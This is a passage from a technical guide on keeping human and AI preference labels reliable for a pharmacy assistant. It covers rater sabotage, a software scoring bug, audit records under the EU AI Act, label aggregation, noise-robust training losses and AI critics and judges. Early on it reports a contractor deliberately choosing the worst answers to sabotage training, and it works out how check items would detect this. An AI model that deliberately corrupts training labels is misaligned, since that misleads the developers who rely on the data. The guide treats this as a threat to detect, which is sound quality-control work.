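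Very stable labels are weaker evidence that a rater used a model. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert and three families of language models divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each one. In sessions months apart, the expert divided the text in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Shvets argues that if labels presented as human are as stable as the divisions, they look like a model's. But this was one person doing interpretive work, and raters doing other kinds of work, such as a pharmacist who looks up every dose, should give the same label twice.

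A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, sometimes to sabotage the training. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, given the hundreds of other raters. This account is also anonymous, and the sabotaged work may not have been for OpenAI.

A single saboteur would make some difference in a project the size of the pharmacy's. If one of the 25 pharmacists always chose the worse answer, that person would rate 12% of comparisons, given three raters for each. If the other pharmacists err 18% of the time, the majority label on those comparisons would be wrong about 33% of the time instead of 9%. Check items would catch this saboteur quickly, since someone who always picks the worse answer gets none right. They would also catch someone who guesses between two answers, who would get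 16 out of 20 right less than 1% of the time. A pharmacist who cheated only on questions about one company's drugs would be much harder to catch.

### A fault in the software

Labels can also go wrong after raters have done their job. The AI model GPT-4 was the rater for UltraFeedback, the public preference data set that Wu cited. It gave scores and written reasons for 256,000 answers to 64,000 prompts (SourcePulse, *UltraFeedback by OpenBMB*). On the code-sharing site GitHub, dvsrepo (2023) reported that some answers with the lowest overall scores, 1 or less, were recorded with high ones, such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5 (*Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*).

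The team found the fault while using Argilla, a tool for inspecting data, to train a model called Notus. In the notes that accompany Notus, dvilasuero writes that the team sorted the preferred answers by score and read some of those at the top. Most had a score of 10, but GPT-4's written critiques of them were highly negative. The team found the same mismatch in the data for another model, Zephyr.

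The bug probably affected fewer examples than Wu reported. Wu wrote that it affected the preferred answer in nearly half the examples, but the Notus team had narrowed it down to about 2,000. The preferred answer did change in about half the data set when the team replaced the overall score with the average of GPT-4's separate ratings, but most of those changes probably came from the new scoring method rather than the bug.

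No check item that tested only GPT-4's judgement would have caught this fault, so the developer also has to test the path from the rater's screen to the training file. It can enter a few dozen known judgements, including the highest and lowest scores and both answer orders, then look them up in the file that the training program reads. This test is essential when answer order is randomised. If the software shows half the pairs in reverse and doesn't convert the choices back, half the labels are reversed and the data set as a whole contains no information about which answers are better. The developer should repeat the test after every software update. Someone should also read the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each batch alongside the written reasons.

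### Records for an outside auditor

An auditor should be able to pick any label in the training file and trace it back to the person who gave it and what they had in front of them. For each judgement, the developer should keep:

- the question, both answers in full, the model version that wrote them and the order on the screen;
- the passage from the dosing guide, with its edition, and the version of the instructions;
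- a code for the rater, linked to a separate record of qualifications and declared interests;
- the original label and reason, and the time the rater took;
- any second rating, adjudication or correction, with its date, author and reason.

The auditor also needs the check items and the sources for their correct labels, every rater's results, the reasons for removing any rater, and the software tests. The supplier may hold much of this, so the contract should give the developer access to it. Lambert reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed until customers threatened legal or financial action.

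The European Union's AI Act will make some of this record-keeping a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The current text of the Act's article on data governance, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires practices suited to the system's purpose, including for annotation and labelling. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, look for biases that could affect health and safety, and identify gaps in the data. For the pharmacy assistant, stating those assumptions means saying whether a label records which answer is safer or only which one a pharmacist preferred.

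Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". It sets no maximum error rate, minimum level of agreement between raters or minimum number of raters, so developers have to choose their own standards and be able to defend them.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out more specific requirements for technical documentation. Where relevant, the documentation must cover the origin of the data, how the developer selected it, the labelling procedures and the cleaning methods. It must also include test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

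The EU AI Act's high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for systems covered by Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Commission argued for more time because the technical standards weren't ready, and that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The 2028 date could apply to the pharmacy assistant if it counts as a regulated medical device. Its developer should start keeping the records now, because labels collected in 2026 may still be in use in 2028, when people are unlikely to remember which instructions a pharmacist was following.

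## Combining and correcting the labels

Three pharmacists judge each of the assistant's comparisons and often disagree, but most training programs are built to take one label per comparison. The developer has to combine the judgements and decide what to do with labels that look wrong and whether to adjust the training loss for the mistakes that remain. It also has to recognise disagreements in which both sides are right, because treating either side as a mistake would teach the assistant something false.

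### Majority, average or weighted vote

A majority vote gives a 2–1 split the same label as a unanimous choice. The developer can preserve the difference by training on all three judgements, which amounts to averaging them. A reward model that fits a 2–1 split exactly learns a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69, whereas a unanimous vote sets no upper limit on the gap.

Both methods give every pharmacist the same influence. Suppose a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time chooses A, and two who are right 65% of the time choose B. If A is better, the chance of getting these three labels is 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.116. If B is better, it is 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.021. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the labels came in, the chance that A is better is now 0.116 / (0.116 + 0.021), or about 85%, even though two of the three pharmacists chose B.

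The developer can take these accuracies from check items. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates them from the raters' labels alone. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes it as an approximation to the weights one would get by counting each rater's mistakes against known answers. It works like this:

1. Guess the right label for each comparison, usually from the share of raters who chose each answer.
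2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each rater's record. When A is probably better, how often does this rater choose A, choose B or declare a tie? Do the same for each other right label.
3. Work out how common each right label is overall.
4. Recalculate the probability of each label for every comparison, using the multiplication above and starting from the overall shares.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

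The method can work without known answers because accurate raters agree with others more often. In the example, the best pharmacist agrees with each colleague on 63.5% of comparisons, and the two colleagues agree with each other on 54.5%. If g₁₂ is the agreement between raters 1 and 2, and all three err independently and equally in both directions, then

(2 × accuracy of rater 1 − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1)

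This gives 0.27 × 0.27 / 0.09, or 0.81, so the accuracy of rater 1 is 95%.

The calculation fails when raters make the same errors. If the two weaker pharmacists copied the same chatbot, which was right 65% of the time, they would always agree, and the formula would estimate their accuracy at 100% and the careful pharmacist's at 63.5%. The developer should therefore include the check items in the calculation, with their known labels fixed, and compare each rater's estimated accuracy with their score on those items.

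Keeping a full record for each rater is particularly useful for safety labels. Suppose each pharmacist flags 40% of harmful answers and 1% of safe ones, and 1% of answers are harmful. If one pharmacist flags an answer and two pass it, the majority label is "safe", but the chance of harm is about 13%, which is high enough to justify review by a senior pharmacist. The figures used in this calculation are rough, though. If 25 pharmacists share the work, each sees only about 24 harmful answers, so the margin of error on a catch rate of 40% is about 20 points.

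Dawid-Skene has helped more in some tests than in others. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters who gave three, five or seven votes per item, and Dawid-Skene found the right label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The lead fell to about three points without hostile raters. It rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, as tired pharmacists might when checking for harmful answers. A simpler scheme that weighted raters by how often they matched the consensus barely helped with three votes per item, because each rater's own vote was a third of that consensus.

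*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) used majority vote instead, citing earlier studies in which it beat Dawid-Skene with 10 to 20 fairly good raters. The majority of that many fairly good raters is usually right, so weighting the raters adds little. Weighting can help more when only three pharmacists judge each comparison.

### Training on reliability-weighted labels

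*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds Dawid-Skene into DPO. Its method, RGPO, infers which of two responses is better, or whether they are tied, and drops the ties. It then weights each remaining comparison according to how strongly the reliable raters agree. At the usual setting, the weight runs from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote, so disputed comparisons still count for more than half as much as undisputed ones.

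In the three-pharmacist example, RGPO would train on A but with a weight of only about 0.51. The second step weights raters in proportion to their reliability, so the two weaker pharmacists together slightly outweigh the best one.

The researchers tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and three training methods: DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. AI judges compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks. RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B after training on MultiPref.

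| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the comparisons raters were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without Dawid-Skene | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without the agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Dawid-Skene accounts for most of the gain. Part of that gain may come from training on fewer disputed comparisons, because the share classed as ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. RGPO's largest improvement came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where it raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% the model scored before any of this training.

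Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they adjusted only a small set of added weights in each model, and that larger or fully trained models may respond differently. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. Some MultiPref raters got very low reliability scores mainly because they had labelled so few items. The study also used only judgements of helpfulness, so it can't show whether RGPO reduces harmful failures. A hospital that used RGPO should send comparisons with a safety flag to a senior pharmacist before the program can class them as ties and drop them.

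### Dropping, relabelling or keeping doubtful items

A program can also flag labels that seem wrong, so that the developer can drop them, reverse them or have someone check them. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the program flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It then flags 1,700 labels, 900 of which are correct.

| Treatment of the 1,700 flagged labels | Labels left | Wrong labels left |
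|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) |
| Reverse them | 10,000 | 1,100 (11%) |
| Drop them | 8,300 | 200 (2.4%) |
| Have a pharmacist check them, without error | 10,000 | 200 (2%) |

Reversing the labels makes the data worse, even though the program is much better than chance. Dropping them works well on average but removes 900 correct labels, which are likely to be the unusual cases. Checking all 1,700 would cost about $21,000, at five minutes each and $150 an hour.

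In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four public data sets. The best method overall used six public reward models and flagged a comparison when more than half of them scored the rejected answer higher. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the cleaned data and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

| Data set | No cleaning | Flagged items dropped | Flagged labels reversed |
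|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Dropping comparisons worked better than reversing their labels on all four datasets. Reversing did the most damage on PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety, possibly because the six models favored helpfulness where the raters had favored caution. Dropping can also lower scores, as it did on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the score fell to 3.27 when the researchers dropped only the comparisons on which all six models disagreed with the label. The scores come from a reward model, which may share the preferences of the six models that chose which comparisons to remove.

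Some programs look for labels that conflict with those on similar items. The method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* leaves out the items that fit worst. When the researchers reversed some of the training labels, it predicted the true labels better than 16 alternatives. The method assumes that correct labels are more consistent with those on similar items than wrong labels are, which the paper acknowledges may not hold when errors are systematic. The assumption could also fail for pharmacy questions, because two questions about enoxaparin may differ only in the patient's kidney function yet need different doses.

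The alternative is to pay people to check only selected items. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every comparison and trained a reward model on the labels. They then ranked the comparisons by how strongly the reward model's scores favoured GPT-4o's choice. They kept the labels at the top of the ranking, reversed those at the very bottom and had people label the next group up. Each human label counted four times in the next round of training. After several rounds, the final reward model labelled the whole data set.

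With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. A model trained on the resulting labels beat its starting version 58.1% of the time. The win rate was 55.7% for a model trained entirely on human labels and 52.5% for one given human labels for a random 6% of the items.

These figures probably overstate the savings, because the "human" labels came from the existing data set rather than from new labelling. The researchers had first trained a reward model on that data and reversed the 25% of labels that the model disagreed with, so the method was tested against labels already changed to agree with a reward model. To justify the changes, they show that a model trained on the altered labels won 55.7% of comparisons, against 51.0% for one trained on the originals. This is evidence that the changes helped on average, but it doesn't show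 that each one was right.

Selective checking also misses confident mistakes. If GPT-4o consistently labels a dangerous dose as the better answer, the reward model will learn to score it higher, and the label will land in the trusted group. Xu and colleagues check less than 0.1% of the data from that group, which would be fewer than ten of the pharmacy's comparisons. If 5% of those labels were wrong, ten random checks would find no errors about 60% of the time. A hospital should also check a larger random sample and every comparison in which a stated dose differs from its own guide.

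### Losses that allow for wrong labels

If the developer knows how often labels are wrong, it can leave them in place and change the loss. Let e again be the error rate, and let s = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the reward model's estimate of the chance that a careful rater would make the recorded choice. Slips turn that chance into (1 − e)s + e(1 − s). Ordinary training fits s itself to the labels. The corrected loss fits the whole expression:

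loss = −log[(1 − e)s + e(1 − s)]

In the earlier example, slips reversed 20% of labels and cut the share favouring A from 90% to 74%. Ordinary training learns the 74%. Training with the corrected loss recovers the original share, s, which satisfies 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.74 and so equals 90%.

The correction also weakens the effect of surprising labels. In the first enoxaparin example, the surprising label pushed on the score gap with a strength of 0.82 and the expected one with 0.18. At an assumed error rate of 20%, these fall to 0.29 and 0.13. If the reward model is almost certain, with a gap of 4 points, the push from a surprising label falls from 0.98 to 0.05. This helps when the label is a mistake. But if the reward model confidently prefers a dangerous dose, a pharmacist's correct label will have almost no effect. For labels that a senior pharmacist has verified, the developer should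 set the assumed error rate, e, close to zero.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this loss that differs only by a constant, for both reward models and DPO. The paper proves that assuming too high an error rate does no harm, whereas assuming too low a rate leaves some of the distortion in place. The proof requires every comparison to have one right answer that careful raters always choose. In the example above, however, 10% of careful raters prefer B. If the developer set e at 30% instead of 20%, no value of s could fit the labels, and training would keep widening the gap as if everyone preferred A. Guessing high is therefore reasonable for questions with one right answer, such as doses, but not for matters of taste.

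An older correction, rDPO, comes from Chowdhury and colleagues' *Provably Robust DPO*:

loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as recorded) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random labeling errors, this loss equals the loss on error-free labels. But it strengthens each label's effect on the model by e / (1 − 2e), even when the label is wrong.

Whether the corrections work depends on the kind of error. Wang and colleagues reversed labels in HH-RLHF at a fixed rate. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reversed labels in UltraFeedback at a rate that depended on features of the two answers, such as their length. Their loss, FA-DPO, has the same form as the corrected loss above but uses a separate estimated error rate for each comparison.

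| Test | Labels reversed | Plain DPO | rDPO | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate: wins against the starting model | 0% | 85.4% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| | 20% | 80.4% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| | 40% | 69.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Rate depends on the answers: accuracy on clean comparisons | 20% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| | 40% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |

Both corrections recovered most of the lost performance when errors occurred at a fixed rate, but rDPO did no better than plain DPO when errors depended on the answers. Real raters' mistakes are probably more like the second case, since people make more mistakes on some kinds of answers than on others.

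FA-DPO's accuracy didn't fall when the share of reversed labels doubled, but this result may not carry over to real mistakes. The simulation reversed labels according to features that included length, and FA-DPO used length to predict the reversals. In a hospital, nobody knows in advance which features go with mistakes. FA-DPO can also train towards the opposite choice when it estimates that a label is more likely wrong than right, and this carries the same risk as reversing labels.

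None of these losses can detect an error that most pharmacists share. If 60% of labels favour a dangerous answer, correcting for random error will raise the estimated share of careful raters who prefer it above 60%.

### Where published error rates come from

The corrected loss is sensitive to e, so a developer should be wary of published estimates of e, such as the 10% to 39% for HH-RLHF. If 60% of labels favour A, the corrected loss gives a gap of 0.5 points when e is 12% and 3.0 points when e is 39%.

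The 39% comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples, and the paper doesn't report that anyone checked them. HH-RLHF has only about 160,000 comparisons, so the program apparently scored each answer separately. It can then flag a good answer that lost to a slightly better one, even though the rater made no mistake. By the same method, 48% of labels would be wrong in SHP, another public dataset, which is close to the 50% expected from random labels, but only 4% would be wrong in HelpSteer.

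The 25% of labels that the RLTHF researchers reversed is also a count of disagreements with a reward model. Wu's lower estimate is based on agreement between people. None of these figures came from looking up the right answers, which the pharmacy's developer can do for a random sample of its own labels.

### When both sides are right

Some hospitals give patients with a blood clot and healthy kidneys 1 mg of enoxaparin per kilogram every twelve hours, and others give 1.5 mg per kilogram once a day. Two competent pharmacists could therefore choose different answers for an 80 kg patient without either label being a mistake.

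Dawid-Skene handles such cases badly because it assumes each comparison has one right label. If 16 of the 25 pharmacists trained with one regimen and 9 with the other, the method would rate the nine as less accurate and give their labels less weight on every other question. Huang and colleagues write that their inferred preference isn't meant to impose a single correct answer, but RGPO still trains on one choice or drops the item.

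Before combining the labels, the developer should ask each side for its source. If only one side can cite current guidance, the other has probably made a mistake. If both can, the developer has three options.

The right regimen may depend on something the question leaves out, such as kidney function. Borgohain and Mariathas found that disagreement in HealthBench was highest, at 30%, on criteria about seeking context. The hospital should therefore specify when the assistant should ask for the missing fact and when it should answer with a caveat.

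If the hospital uses the twelve-hourly regimen, the instructions should include a house rule that raters prefer it. Raters should still mark the daily regimen as safe, or the assistant will learn that an accepted treatment is dangerous. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a suggestion that judging against dated versions of clinical guidelines instead of expert opinion would reduce disagreement. The developer also needs the dates so that it can revise labels when the rule changes.

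If the hospital has no reason to choose between the regimens, the developer can train on both labels. An even split trains the reward model to score the two answers equally, so the ideal policy keeps whatever balance between them the starting model had. The developer could also offer raters a third answer that explains both regimens.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping more than one valid answer. Twenty people in Malaysia judged three answers to each of 107 questions, with three people per question. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most people accepted. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

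The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study still supports asking about each answer separately, as the pharmacists' instruction sheet does for safety and accuracy.

### More ratings or more items

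With 30,000 judgements to spend, the developer could have three pharmacists judge each of 10,000 comparisons or one pharmacist judge each of 30,000. At an error rate of 18%, a majority of three is wrong about 9% of the time. Using the (1 − 2e)² formula for how much information a label holds, the two plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Error per label | Equivalent number of error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
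| 10,000 comparisons, majority of three | 9% | about 6,900 |
| 30,000 comparisons, one rating each | 18% | about 12,300 |

For routine training data, collecting more comparisons is a better use of the budget than collecting repeat votes on the same ones. This assumes that errors are random and independent, that new comparisons are as useful as the old ones, and that writing extra answers costs little compared with a pharmacist's time. Training on all three votes instead of the majority would narrow the difference. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) similarly found that, for search engines on a fixed budget, marking one relevant passage for every query produced better rankings than marking several for fewer queries. The analogy is loose because those extra labels were for different passages, not second opinions on the same one.

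Collecting more data does not replace checking it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set barely improved a reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 carefully selected and checked comparisons beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Extra ratings are worthwhile where a single label has to be right. If each pharmacist independently catches 40% of harmful answers, three will catch 78% between them and five will catch 92%. If each also flags 1% of safe answers, five pharmacists will send about 5% of the safe answers to a senior colleague for review. Measuring agreement and estimating each rater's accuracy also require some overlap between raters. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used a similar mix, with many physicians' ratings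 on a core set and extra ratings only where needed.

As a rule of thumb, the developer could buy one rating for a routine comparison, three where it needs to measure the raters, and five where a wrong label could teach the assistant something dangerous:

| Use | Comparisons | Ratings each | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine training data | 15,000 | 1 | 15,000 |
| Measuring agreement and accuracy | 2,000 | 3 | 6,000 |
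| High-risk questions | 1,500 | 5 | 7,500 |
| Senior review of flags and splits | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Total | | | 30,000 |

If pharmacists tend to miss the same errors, the fourth and fifth ratings add little, and the money is better spent having one person look up every dose.

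## Using AI to help or replace raters

Having a pharmacist look up every dose is slow, and an AI model can do some of the checking cheaply. There are three ways to use one. An AI critic points out possible faults in the answers, and a person then decides. An AI judge can apply criteria that experts have written, or it can choose the better answer itself, and its preference becomes the label.

| Arrangement | Procedure | What it saves | How its errors enter the training data |
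|---|---|---|---|
| AI critic | The critic lists possible faults, and the rater checks them and chooses | Time spent searching for faults | The rater believes a false alarm, or stops looking because the critic found nothing |
| AI judge with experts' criteria | Experts write the criteria once, and the judge marks every answer against them | Expert time on each new answer | The judge misapplies a criterion, or the experts left a fault off the list |
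| AI judge that chooses | The judge reads two answers and picks one | Nearly all expert time | The judge's own habits, such as favouring length, become labels |

An AI judge that misreads a criterion will probably make the same mistake on every similar answer, whereas a pharmacist who misreads a unit while rating gets one label wrong. Running the judge again won't remove these shared errors.

### What AI critics find

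OpenAI built an early critic, CriticGPT, to review computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

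CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent 50 minutes on a review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. They also reported more nonexistent bugs, though fewer than CriticGPT did.

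McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases the critique substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without critiques rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The difference doesn't measure how much the critic helped people find faults, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. The researchers did not train a model on the corrected labels, and they warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own.

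By late 2025, an AI reviewer was checking every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. The same model also wrote code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer were positive, but this is weak evidence about the bugs it missed.

AI critics are worse at catching omissions than other errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so using more than one critic can help a lot. The seven errors they all missed were deletions. A missing bleeding warning is also an omission, so the pharmacy's critic needs a list of what each answer must contain. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when a developer combines several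 critics.

*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) did measure false alarms. It used two AI models with web search to check answers to questions about pancreatic cancer, and counted a statement as wrong only if both models rejected it. Compared with a manual review of 100 answers, this method had a false-alarm rate of 5.8% and a miss rate of 3.2%. If those rates held for the pharmacy's 20,000 answers, 200 of them harmful, the checkers would catch about 194 harmful answers and wrongly flag about 1,150 safe ones, so only about one in seven flagged answers would be harmful. Having a pharmacist check every flagged answer would still cost only about $17,000 at the rates used earlier, compared with $250,000 to check all 20,000.

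Those rates may be optimistic for the pharmacy, because half of the 100 answers came from a small, error-prone model whose mistakes may have been easy to spot. *ACT as Human* (2025), which used AI critics to find wrong labels on images, reports false alarms on 5–15% of the data. At 15%, checking the flags would cost about $40,000.

### How people use the advice

How much a critic helps also depends on how raters use its advice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Online workers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and so did an AI fact-checker that could search the web. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or less, they used the workers' majority verdict instead.

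| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One worker | 75.1% |
| Majority of workers | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with workers deciding the 280 low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with workers also seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the unaided workers 71.3%. Showing workers search results and quotations helped them, but showing them the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much. As workers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading assistance made them less accurate, so help that works in a pilot may not keep working.

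*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up with the same lead researcher, found much less benefit. Combining people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a person. On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where its suggestions were right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

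Experts also change their judgements after seeing an AI's. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos, then scored them again after seeing an AI judge's scores and explanations. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.38 to 0.50. But the error fell by 0.05 to 0.10, rather than 0.14, when the reference scores came only from people who had not seen the AI's output. No group rescored the videos without AI, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the scores. *EduPanel* treats the higher agreement as separate evidence that the AI helped, which is doubtful because experts who see the same advice will tend to agree more even when it is wrong.

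Some people trust AI more than others. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators with a favourable view of AI left more of its labelling errors uncorrected. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, one expert added most of the events the AI suggested. That expert missed the fewest real events but also marked many false ones. The pharmacy's developer should therefore track how often each pharmacist changes a label after seeing a critique, and whether each change was right.

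### AI judges that apply experts' criteria

An AI judge with written criteria can grade answers that no pharmacist will read, including those the policy writes during reinforcement learning, as in the ORBIT trial of rubrics. Two clinical studies from 2026 show how closely such judges can match clinicians.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, studied Hyperscribe, an AI system that writes medical notes from recorded appointments. Its maker, Canvas Medical, funded the study. For each of 823 encounters, 87 of them synthetic, two clinicians each chose the best and worst of several notes and wrote a rubric. The researchers accepted a rubric only if an AI judge using it always scored that clinician's best note above the worst. OpenAI's o3 model also wrote a rubric for each encounter. The AI judge then applied all three rubrics to ten notes per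 encounter from each of seven Hyperscribe versions.

The researchers compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rankings put 71% of pairs in the same order.

| Hyperscribe versions | Two clinicians' rubrics (median tau) | A clinician's and o3's rubric (median tau) |
|---|---|---|
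| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

By the end, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' about as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other. But about two-thirds of the narrowing in the gap came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. Shah and colleagues explain that the later notes were better and more alike, which made them harder to rank. They attribute the rest of the narrowing to improvement in o3's rubrics. However, o3 wrote only one rubric per encounter, so the change in the notes probably explains the rest too.

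No clinician ranked the ten notes directly, so the study shows only that o3's criteria produced rankings similar to those from clinicians' criteria. Its rubrics cost about $0.02 each, compared with $29.50 for the clinicians'. The study covers how faithfully a note recorded an appointment, and doesn't test whether a judge can recognise unsafe treatment. Zhao and colleagues found that AI-written rubrics raised scores by an average of 17.9 points while keeping models in roughly the same order. The higher scores might not matter when choosing between models, but they would when deciding whether one is good enough.

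*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with physicians directly. Two groups of physicians in China each made the same 82,500 decisions about whether answers from 11 AI models met specific criteria. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them still in residency training, and the second had 45 who were more senior. The study measured agreement with macro-F1, which is the average of the positive agreement described earlier for "met" and for "not met".

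| Compared with the physicians | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| The other physician group (average over the 11 models) | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' labels | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The trained judge agreed with each group of physicians more than the groups agreed with each other. A hospital could train a small judge in the same way, but it would probably score lower on new questions, because Zheng and colleagues tested theirs on answers from models it had not seen in training, but apparently on the same 250 cases and criteria. GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians, marking 37% of criteria as met, compared with 51% and 54% for the two groups. Its agreement scores were still close to those of the untrained Qwen model.

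Other studies also find that judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Zhao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.53 between their judge and cancer specialists in training, and 0.52 between the specialists themselves. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated HealthBench's check on 3,000 examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, compared with 0.681 between physicians. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement with experts of 66–96% across 13 studies, but the result depends on the comparison. In one of those studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

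### Why matching human agreement does not prove correctness

Suppose each pharmacist independently departs from the group's usual choice on 18% of comparisons. Two pharmacists then agree about 70% of the time, while a judge that always makes the usual choice agrees with each pharmacist 82% of the time. The judge's rate is higher because it is perfectly consistent, and it would be just as high if the usual choice were wrong.

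Suppose the pharmacists' usual choice is wrong on 5% of comparisons, perhaps because a polished answer hides a bad dose. A judge that copies those mistakes still agrees with each pharmacist 82% of the time. A judge that is always right agrees 0.95 × 82% + 0.05 × 18% of the time, or about 79%. A developer that picked the judge with the higher agreement would therefore pick the one that repeats the pharmacists' errors.

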